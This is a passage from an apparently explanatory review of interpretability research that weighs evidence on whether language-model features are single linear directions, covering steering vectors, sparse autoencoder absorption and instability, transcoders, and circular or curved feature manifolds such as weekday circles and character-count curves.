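Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran experiments on five traits in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector made little difference to the output. For sentiment in Llama, two extraction methods gave steering vectors 123 degrees apart, but their outputs differed by less than the usual threshold for a negligible effect. This is less surprising if neither vector changed the output much, since the outputs would then be similar anyway. Steering clearly works in *MetaOthello* (2026),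 which trained models on several versions of Othello. A probe direction learned for one version could edit the board in another nearly as well as that version's own direction, even when the two directions were only moderately similar.

These results weaken the case for treating a vector that steers towards honesty as the honesty atom. They do not refute the weak LRH, since a direction can still control a behaviour even if other directions control it equally well.

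### Why layers favour linear codes

There is a good theoretical reason to expect linear features. A neuron can extract a linear feature in a single step, without the extra computation a nonlinear code would require. Different neurons can also extract different combinations of features from the same activation.

Features need to be more than linearly separable for a network to compute with them easily. Two groups of activations can be linearly separable even if the gap between them is tiny. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove that when two features are separable only in this weak sense, an MLP layer may be unable to make "both features are present" linearly separable. They therefore use a stricter definition, under which a dot product must recover each feature's value to within a small error on every input. Features that meet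 this definition are easy to combine. For two on-or-off features x and y, a single neuron computing ReLU(x + y − 1) outputs 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can be accurate even when the gap is tiny, so its accuracy doesn't show that a feature meets the stricter definition.

The theory is most precise at the end of the network. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation h with an output vector u for that token. It then converts the scores into probabilities in such a way that

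log(P(queen) / P(king)) = h · (u_queen − u_king)

The choice between "queen" and "king" therefore depends on how far h extends along one direction. If the differences between other pairs, such as "woman" and "man", are nearly parallel to it, the model has a general gender direction.

Lee and colleagues review work in which Park and colleagues used word pairs like these to connect three meanings of "linear": the pairs' differences line up, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. The ordinary dot product is not enough to connect them, because stretching the activation space and adjusting the output vectors to compensate would change the angles between directions without changing any probabilities. Park and colleagues therefore replaced u · v with a "causal inner product", uᵀMv, which does connect the three meanings. They chose the matrix M so that concepts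 that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, are perpendicular.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested Llama 2 7B and found directions for gender, translation and other concepts, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts. It also treated perpendicular directions for unrelated concepts as evidence. Later work weakened that evidence, because almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The framework also needs opposed pairs of words, so it is hard to apply to concepts with no obvious opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

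The proof covers only the last layer because it relies on the output formula, which computes the scores from that layer's activation with a dot product. An activation in the middle of the network first passes through many nonlinear layers, so the same argument doesn't apply. Yet experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle. One broad study of a 28-layer model found that probes and steering worked best at the fifteenth layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

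### How many features can a layer hold?

Superposition is useful only if the network can also read the features it stores. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats storing and reading as separate requirements. Suppose a layer has m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. If the network stores the features linearly but can read them by any method, older results show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. If it must also read each feature with a dot product, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and the paper proves that the number cannot be much lower.

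The k² comes from interference. In the worst case, the errors from all k active features add up, so each can contribute at most ε/k if the total error is to stay below ε. The number of dimensions needed to keep the overlap between directions that small grows with the square of k.

With a million possible features and constant factors ignored, doubling the number of active features from 10 to 20 raises the first formula from about 115 to 216 and the second from about 1,400 to 5,500. The total number of features matters much less because it appears only inside a logarithm. If the number of active features is fixed, the total number that a layer can hold and still read linearly grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Adding a threshold and a ReLU to the readout doesn't help much.

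So limited space is not an objection to the strong LRH as long as few features are active at once. The bounds cover every possible combination of k features, but a real network might save space by allowing errors on combinations that rarely occur. The bounds also don't show whether networks store their features this way.

The phrase "the direction of a feature" is ambiguous in another way, because the direction that stores a feature can differ from the one that reads it. Suppose that a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. Reading "cat" with (1, −0.75) and "happy" with (0, 1.25) recovers both perfectly, because each reading direction is perpendicular to the other feature's storage direction. Researchers train a probe to find a reading direction, but steering should add a storage direction, so two researchers could correctly report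 different vectors for the same feature.

### From many linear features to all of them

The 512 concepts that Beaglehole and colleagues studied can't be used to estimate what share of a network's features are linear, because they weren't drawn at random from a complete list of those features. If 512 features drawn that way all turned out to be linear, we could say with 95 per cent confidence that less than about 0.6 per cent of the network's features were nonlinear. But nobody has such a list. The researchers started with concepts that people already have names for, so their sample could not have included an unfamiliar internal variable such as Smith's loop counter. Their method also returned a direction for each concept, whatever shape the model's representation had.

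Steering a model successfully with a direction doesn't show that the underlying feature is linear. If a model represents the days of the week on a circle, adding a vector that points towards Tuesday could still make it talk about Tuesday. Hundreds of successful steering vectors are good evidence that directions are useful for controlling models, and many may correspond to real linear features, but they don't show what share of a network's features are linear. Counting failed probes wouldn't measure that share either, since the Othello board would have been counted as a failure if nobody had tried a second set of labels.

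## Does a larger dictionary come closer to a complete list of features?

If each feature of a network has its own direction, a larger SAE should find features that a smaller one missed. Templeton and colleagues speculated that Claude 3 Sonnet might have orders of magnitude more features than the 34 million latents in their largest dictionary. Training larger SAEs is appealing because scaling has worked so well for language models. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith doubts that the conditions that made scaling work there also hold for SAEs. A language model's loss directly measures how well it predicts text, which is the goal, whereas an SAE's loss measures reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, which are only proxies for finding features.

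### Nine atoms for six features

Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes using one direction for each colour (red, blue and green) and one for each shape (circle, triangle and square). It represents a blue square by adding the blue direction to the square direction. The true list has six features, but an SAE with enough latents could instead learn nine, one for each combination, and its loss would be lower than if it learned the six.

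Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and of length one. An SAE with the six true atoms rebuilds a blue square with two latents at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" latent points along the sum of the two directions, which has length √2, so it can rebuild the same activation with a penalty of about 1.41λ. With ten attributes of three values each, there would be 30 true atoms and 59,049 combinations. A researcher training wider and wider SAEs on such a network could keep finding new latents with clear labels long after finding everything the network represents.

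In the limiting case, the SAE has one latent for every activation in its training data, so its dictionary is a copy of the data. Smith credits this observation to Leo Gao, who noted in a paper with OpenAI that it makes the limit of infinite width uninteresting. If the encoder can tell the activations apart, no other SAE can have a lower loss. Leaving aside the fixed offset, the penalty for a reconstruction is λ times the total length of the arrows that add up to it. By the triangle inequality, that total is at least the length of the reconstruction itself, and a single arrow achieves this minimum.

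Smith compares this to Borges's story "Funes the Memorious". Funes remembers everything but cannot think abstractly. He invents a system that gives every natural number its own name, such as "the Whale", and cannot understand the narrator's objection that this is the opposite of a number system. A catalogue of atoms could likewise become more and more precise without helping anyone understand the network.

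Real SAEs have far fewer latents than training examples, but the problem appears well before the two numbers are equal. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clusters in a 100-dimensional space, which has two true features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents for every penalty weight up to about 7. Finding finer latents in a wider SAE therefore doesn't show that the network has finer features.

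### Splitting and absorption

Researchers call it feature splitting when one latent in a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Bricken and colleagues. Their small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, while a larger SAE had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

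For example, suppose the activation for a comma is a "punctuation" direction plus a smaller direction specific to commas. An SAE with room for only one latent learns the punctuation direction and leaves the rest as error. With more room, it can learn a latent for commas that points along the sum of both directions, and similar latents for full stops and question marks. Each of these handles its own case without the general punctuation latent, so that latent disappears. The dictionary is then missing a concept that the model may use, as Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

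Splitting is often harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, which are easy to recombine. They were more worried about a variant they named feature absorption, in which the general latent remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover.

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction specific to the word "short", both of length one and perpendicular. The activation for "sand" contains s, and the activation for "short" contains s + t. An SAE with latents along s and t needs both for "short", at a penalty of 2λ. Now make two changes:

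- The "short" latent adds s + t to the reconstruction instead of t.
- The "starts with S" latent takes the dot product with s − t instead of s.

On "sand", the "starts with S" latent still has an activation of 1. On "short", its activation is 1 − 1 = 0, and the "short" latent supplies both parts. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty on "short" falls to 1.41λ. Shi and colleagues show that one can make these changes gradually while the penalty keeps falling, so training can lead to absorption.

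Chanin and colleagues produced the effect with four made-up features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent turned off whenever the specific feature was present. The SAE had a latent for every feature, so a shortage of latents can't explain this.

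They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using prompts that asked for a word's first letter. One latent seemed to track words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short", although a linear probe could read the S from the same activation. A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Switching that latent off sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer S. Switching it off had no significant effect once they had removed the part of the latent that pointed along the probe's S direction.

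Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers. Average rates reached about 35 per cent and were higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. The test covers only first letters and relies on thresholds set by hand. It may well underestimate absorption, because it counts a case only if the general latent is completely off and a single other latent has clearly taken over. Someone who labels the S latent from its strongest examples would not notice the absorption, because those examples all start with S.

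A narrow dictionary or a strong penalty causes the opposite problem. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with too few latents merge features that tend to occur together. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when an SAE should replace several specific latents with one general one. Suppose k specific features, such as kinds of fruit, are active together, and each differs from their shared direction by an amount α. If every active latent costs λ, then k specific latents cost kλ, while one general latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The general latent is cheaper when

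λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 1 and two active features, the threshold is 2. In synthetic data, the switch occurred within 15 per cent of the predicted value in all 30 settings. Whether "apple" appears in the dictionary can therefore depend on a number the researcher chose.

### Do different dictionaries agree?

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find "canonical units", a unique and complete set of atomic features (ones that can't be broken into smaller parts). They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

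Some of these latents resembled ones the smaller SAE already had, and adding them made its reconstructions worse because it then counted the same information twice. Others had no close match and usually improved the reconstructions. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", which the SAE with 768 lacked. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete, as someone who wants to train larger ones would expect.

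The results on atomicity are harder to reconcile with that plan. Leask and colleagues trained a small SAE, with 2,304 latents, to rebuild the 49,152 directions in a larger one. It used four latents per direction on average, and broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini identified which of five latents in the larger SAE they came from 73 per cent of the time. The small SAE's latents also resembled those of a similarly sized SAE trained directly on the model's activations.

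Many latents in the large SAE were therefore probably combinations, like the blue square. But the second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and nobody tested whether GPT-2 itself uses the parts. A network could have a real "Einstein" feature whose direction happens to lie near those for "scientist" and "Germany".

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested uniqueness more directly. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the numbers the SAE starts with. They paired up the latents to make the total similarity as high as possible. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions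 of length one, so 0.7 means an angle of about 45 degrees.)

In Pythia 160M, a small open model, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 latents. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, they shared 30 per cent. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one SAE. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Widening the SAEs reduced the overlap, which is the opposite of the convergence Smith suggested looking for.

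The result depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement among SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty than among those that keep a fixed number of latents active. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues found matches for 94 per cent of latents between two SAEs with 3,072 latents each.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most latents appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable latents worsened the reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents responded mainly to surface details, such as fragments of words.

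Together, however, the unstable latents covered much the same part of activation space in every run. Any two perpendicular directions in a plane can describe every point in it, so two SAEs can capture the same plane with different directions. Concepts stored on curves are one possible cause of this instability. In such cases the SAEs find the same information but divide it into different features, and the strong feature hypothesis is true only if there is a correct division.

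A network might still have one true list of features even if SAEs trained with different seeds find different ones, because an SAE's loss has many local minima. Agreement between SAEs wouldn't prove much either, since two SAEs could both learn the nine coloured shapes.

### What SAEs leave out

Even the largest SAEs do not rebuild activations perfectly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error, x − x̂, in SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. (This Smith is Logan Smith, not Lewis.) If the error came only from features the SAE had no room for, widening the SAE should eventually remove it. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the best fit was instead

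unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^−0.317

By this formula, going from 16,000 latents to a million reduces the unexplained share from 31 to 22 per cent, but it never falls below 18.6 per cent, however many latents are used.

Engels and colleagues divided the error into a part that a linear function of the activation could predict and a remainder. The predictable part made up between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error. It shrank as the SAEs grew, so it probably contains features they had not yet learned. In the middle layers, the remainder stayed about the same size when the number of active latents was held constant. New SAEs trained on the remainder did worse and produced less interpretable latents. When Engels and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions, the remainder harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to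 its size.

One explanation is that activations contain something that is not a sparse sum of directions, which would contradict the strong LRH if the network uses it. Another is that SAEs are bad at selecting which latents to activate. Engels and colleagues tested this by searching for a better combination of latents for each activation, which reduced the remainder only slightly. The 18.6 per cent floor is an extrapolation beyond the measured widths, so it doesn't prove that larger SAEs must fail. But the larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens as the smaller ones, which would be surprising if each increase in size filled a random set of gaps.

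### Transcoder features that are really neurons

A transcoder works like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of rebuilding an activation. Researchers use transcoders as readable substitutes for MLP layers, whose neurons are polysemantic.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder latents are close copies of MLP neurons. Like a latent, each neuron has a direction it reads from and a direction it writes to. Shabalin and Piotrowski called a latent a "neuron feature" if both its directions closely matched those of a single neuron. Across 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up a small part of most dictionaries but typically accounted for around half of all activations in the later layers. In the Gemma 3 models, their share of late-layer activations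 rose from 58 per cent in the smallest model to 83 per cent in the largest.

They also trained transcoders of different widths on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, twice each with different seeds:

| Latents in the transcoder | Latents that reappeared with another seed | Neuron features among them |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
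| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder about 30 times wider little more than doubled the number of latents that reappeared, and their share of the dictionary fell from about 30 per cent to 2 per cent. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately as Shabalin and Piotrowski do. If the layer computed far more features than it has neurons, and transcoders could find them reliably, the number of reappearing latents (middle column) should have kept growing.

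Neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP on how small input changes affect the output. Many of the other latents had barely moved from their random starting directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the latents at neuron directions instead, training reached the same loss faster but produced a very different dictionary, in which 92 per cent of latents resembled a neuron, up from 11 per cent.

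Transcoders still picked out concepts that single neurons did not. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder latent responded most strongly to the right phrase 76 per cent of the time, while neurons almost never did. A transcoder also combined polysemantic neurons into clean latents for the colour red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model really represents all such concepts. Their main results concern MLP layers in models of up to 27 billion parameters. Neuron features were much rarer in the early layers. We can't tell from these findings whether SAEs on the residual stream have the same problem, because the residual stream has no neurons.

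### Better dictionaries

Defenders of SAEs reply that many of these faults come from the training objective and can be fixed by changing it. One approach judges a reconstruction by its effect on the model's output, either alongside or instead of its distance from the activation. Shi and colleagues describe a result from *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a direction that varied a lot but had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the output used two. However, SAEs trained only to preserve the output learned different features with different seeds, and the researchers had to add a term for later activations to the training objective to make the features stable.

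The best-tested remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, a single SAE with several nested dictionaries. In Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment, the SAE was trained to reconstruct the activation from its first 2,048 latents alone, from its first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors at every size.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose that "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is only in a larger one. The smallest dictionary must rebuild s + t without the "short" latent. Its squared error is 1 if the S latent is active and 2 if absorption has turned it off. Absorption still lets the larger dictionary use one fewer latent, but it now increases the smallest dictionary's error.

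On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 5 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for a similar standard SAE. It needed one latent per first letter instead of three. However, it explained 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72 and took about 50 per cent longer to train. Its scores mostly held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs often got worse. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the faults are not fundamental limits of SAEs. Bussmann and Neel Nanda also worked on the study of canonical units, so some of the critics of SAEs are also defenders.

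*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports that the design greatly reduces absorption and splitting, but finds that it does not eliminate them. In *Tree SAE* (2026), Cao, Nhat and colleagues try to learn which latents belong under which others, and report that their SAE finds such pairs much better than existing designs. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed absorption, splitting and instability across seeds among the main problems with SAEs.

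Some of the scores that favour improved SAEs are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audited a standard set of tests, including one on which Matryoshka SAEs had done especially well. That test measures whether removing a few latents also removes a misleading correlation, such as the one between being a nurse and being a woman. On synthetic data, a dictionary made of the true directions scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The audit did not cover the absorption test, so it does not call into question the fall from 49 to 5 per cent.

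Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions in parts of an SAE at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. According to Shi and colleagues, these SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing facts in one layer. A test of control over a known circuit in the model did distinguish trained SAEs from ones with random directions. So SAEs do learn something from training, but a high interpretability score is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own features.

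Even a perfect Matryoshka SAE would not show that the network has a single hierarchy of features, because researchers impose the nesting and choose its sizes. Gerasimov and colleagues got a more reproducible list by pooling latents from many runs and building a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this SAE explained nearly as much variance as a standard one. But a latent can reappear in every run and still combine several features or fail to activate in some cases where its feature is present.

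Other defenders accept that the list isn't unique. Paulo and Belrose see an SAE's latents as one useful way to divide up activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits their task. This is reasonable, since descriptions by colour and shape and descriptions by combination can both be accurate, and each may be more convenient for some purposes. But accepting this means giving up on enumerative safety, at least in its original form, because checking every entry in one dictionary would not mean checking every feature of the model. Someone who believes the strong feature hypothesis can still say that the true list exists and that SAEs are the wrong tool for finding it. They would then need another tool, since training wider SAEs has made absorption worse and reduced the agreement between runs.

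## Are some features circles or curves instead of single directions?

Two SAEs can find the same plane in activation space but represent it with different directions. We would expect this if the network used the whole plane for a single concept. The standard example of such a concept is the day of the week.

### Seven days on a circle

Number the days from Monday (0) to Sunday (6) and place day k at an angle of 2πk/7, so that neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart:

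day k = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate alone cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, Wednesday from Saturday or Thursday from Friday. The second distinguishes all seven days but puts Thursday between Monday and Tuesday. No other direction in the plane works much better. Along any direction, the seven values must fit into an interval of length 2, so at least two of them are within a third of a unit of each other. On the circle, even neighbouring days are 0.87 apart.

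With both coordinates, adding m days is a rotation by the angle φ = 2πm/7:

new first coordinate = x cos φ − y sin φ

new second coordinate = x sin φ + y cos φ

Saturday is 5 steps after Monday, so three days after Saturday is 5 + 3 = 8 steps after Monday. That is one full turn of the circle plus one step, which is Tuesday. A network that stored the day as a number on a line would have to subtract 7 whenever the sum passed 6.

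### When does a feature need two dimensions?

A plane might simply hold two separate features. Joshua Engels and four co-authors proposed a way to tell the difference in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts that meet one of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, which makes the feature "separable". A place's latitude and longitude might be an example.
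- The feature's values fall into two groups that never occur together, and one group needs fewer dimensions. This makes the feature a "mixture". An example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. A full circle is not separable, because when the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, and the coordinates still depend on each other however the axes are rotated. It is not a mixture either, because a straight line meets a circle in at most two points.

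Under the strict definition, seven days placed at exact points on a circle are a mixture, because a line can pass through Thursday and Friday and miss the other five. Engels's team replaced the two conditions with scores because real activations scatter around such points. The mixture score is the largest share of a feature's values that lie close to a single line, or to a flat surface in higher dimensions. For seven equally common points on a circle, it is two sevenths. For seven ordinary atoms with perpendicular directions, it is six sevenths, because one flat surface can contain six of them. The days on a circle are therefore much less of a mixture than the atoms, but they are not perfectly irreducible.

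The team used SAEs to search for irreducible features. The sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from using two latents to describe each day, so it tends to learn many latents that point in different directions around the plane. The team grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the shapes. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. All three ranked in the top 28 for irreducibility. Mistral 7B, a small open model, also had circles for days and months. The team found few other interpretable multidimensional features, and did not know whether the method had missed some or few existed.

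### Does the model calculate with the circle?

To test whether models use these circles, the team gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 and 10, about as many as expected from guessing.

The researchers then moved the activation's position on the circle from one day to another and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as substituting the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

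These experiments are good evidence that the models read the day from the circle, but they don't show that the models add days by rotating it, because changing the starting day would change the answer under any method of addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses a different method. To find the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

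The clearest evidence comes from copying part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition problem. The model then gave the sum from the month question, sometimes with 100 added, in over 60 per cent of cases. It never named a month, and it distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, but probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25.

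The addition itself uses other circles, on which a number n has the angle 2πn/T, with periods T such as 2, 5 and 10. The position on the period-10 circle, for example, gives the last digit. Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. These neurons fall into groups for different periods, and the model uses them to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Changing the position on these circles changed the answers as expected, although the researchers had to amplify the change tenfold. Llama therefore computes with circular features, but it uses the seven-day circle only to represent an input and, later, the answer.

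### What the wider definition of "linear" concedes

Olah replied to the weekday result that the circle is still linear in the mathematical sense. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, he compares such a shape to an infinite family of one-dimensional features, each a ray from the origin through one point on the shape.

Engels's team agrees. A footnote to their paper describes the circles as linear in that each lies in a small flat subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. Their revised version of superposition is

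h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Here each f is a short list of numbers instead of a single number, and each V maps its list into a separate subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. The claim is still restrictive because the subspaces must be small and can't overlap freely. Otherwise it would hold for any set of activations, since every set lies in some subspace, even if that subspace is the whole activation space.

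The reply keeps much of the usual toolkit but gives up the idea of a list of atomic features. Olah points out that no direction in a circle is special, so two researchers could list different directions and both be right. A complete description would have to name the subspace and the shape within it. This is a different kind of list from the one the strong LRH implies, but people could still use it to check a model if they understood every shape.

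Olah also suggested checking whether a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. If it did, that would be some evidence that the days of the week are one continuous feature rather than just seven features that lie in the same plane.

### A code that breaks the wider definition too

The onion-like codes in recurrent networks are a more serious problem, because scaling a vector changes what it represents. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. The network has to store the whole sequence in one vector before repeating it.

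A simplified version with two symbols shows how the code works. Let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), and multiply the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A, B, B becomes

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0, 0.01) = (1, 0.11)

In (1, 0.11), the first coordinate is larger, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.11), so the second symbol is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0, 0.01), so the third is also B. The network removes one symbol at a time in the same way, by feeding each symbol it outputs back in as its next input. No direction represents only the second position. A probe along B's direction would detect a B in any position, and its reading would be ten times as large for a B in the first position as for one in the second.

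To test which code the networks used, the researchers edited the stored vector and checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence. One edit assumed a separate subspace for each position, another assumed a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and a third assumed the onion code. The table shows how often each edit worked:

| Size of the stored vector | Separate positions | Neighbouring pairs | Onion |
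|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion edit also works in the large networks, which have linear codes, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses the onion code. Csordás and colleagues base their case for the onion code on the two smallest sizes, where both linear edits fail but the networks still solve the task. In networks of size 64, probes for reading all the positions at once also failed, even with a hidden layer. Storing every combination of symbol and position separately would take almost 300 directions in a space of 64 dimensions, while the onion code needs only 30.

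These networks are a counterexample to both versions of the LRH, but weak evidence about language models. Their code suits the task of recalling items in a fixed order, and larger networks had linear codes. Large transformers pack a huge number of features into the residual stream, so Csordás and colleagues suspected that they might face similar pressure to save space, but did not test any.

### Counting characters along a curve

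At least one commercial language model contains a curved code. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. Suppose each line can hold 50 characters, the current one has 42 and the next word is "aluminum". The word and the space before it need 9 characters, so the model should predict a line break. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out how many characters are in the line.

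When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each value of this count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and they needed six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of its variance. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. A single number specifies a position on this curve, even though the curve bends through several dimensions. A linear probe still predicts the count very well after the first layers, explaining 98.5 per cent of the variance, so an accurate probe doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction.

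Removing those six dimensions harmed the prediction of line breaks much more than the prediction of other tokens. When the researchers replaced the activation with the average for a different count, this changed whether the model predicted a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single direction would not be enough to represent a character count. The first is resolution. If each extra character lengthened the vector by the same amount, the vector for 150 characters would be 150 times as long as the vector for one. Transformers handle such a range badly, partly because they rescale activations to a standard length between layers. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish.

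The second reason is that the model has to compare numbers, detecting when the count c is close to the line width w. If both were numbers along a line, their dot product would be proportional to c × w, which keeps growing as c increases instead of peaking when c is near w. On a circle, the dot product of arrows at angles a and b is cos(a − b), which is largest when the angles match. Claude does something similar on its curve. One attention head rotates the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which gives a strong signal when the line is nearly full. Other heads use different offsets, and together the heads give a precise estimate of the space left.

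One can also describe the same mechanism with the dictionary's ten latents for the count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, with two or three active at a time. This description is accurate but breaks a single rotation into many interactions between latents, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also reports latents in open models that are active over limited ranges of positions, and finds that automatic labels often miss these latents' role in counting.

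This is stronger evidence against the strong LRH than the weekday circle, because the model's calculation depends on the shape. It isn't unusual either, since Lee and colleagues list reports of spirals for numbers in two-digit addition and for the periodic table.

### Capturing a curve or tiling it

If some concepts are curves, SAEs are looking for the wrong kind of object. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examine what happens when activations are sums of points on different manifolds:

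h = (a point on manifold 1) + (a point on manifold 2) + …

with only a few manifolds contributing at once. If every manifold is a straight ray, this reduces to the LRH. The researchers use it as a working model and do not claim that networks follow it exactly.

An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. It captures the manifold if a small, fixed group of latents is active for every point and spans the subspace that contains the manifold. For the days of the week, the same few latents would be active every day, and only their strengths would change. The SAE tiles the manifold if different latents cover different stretches of it, for example with one latent for each day. Tiling comes in two forms. In shattering, the latents hardly overlap, while in dilution, many redundant latents are active for each point.

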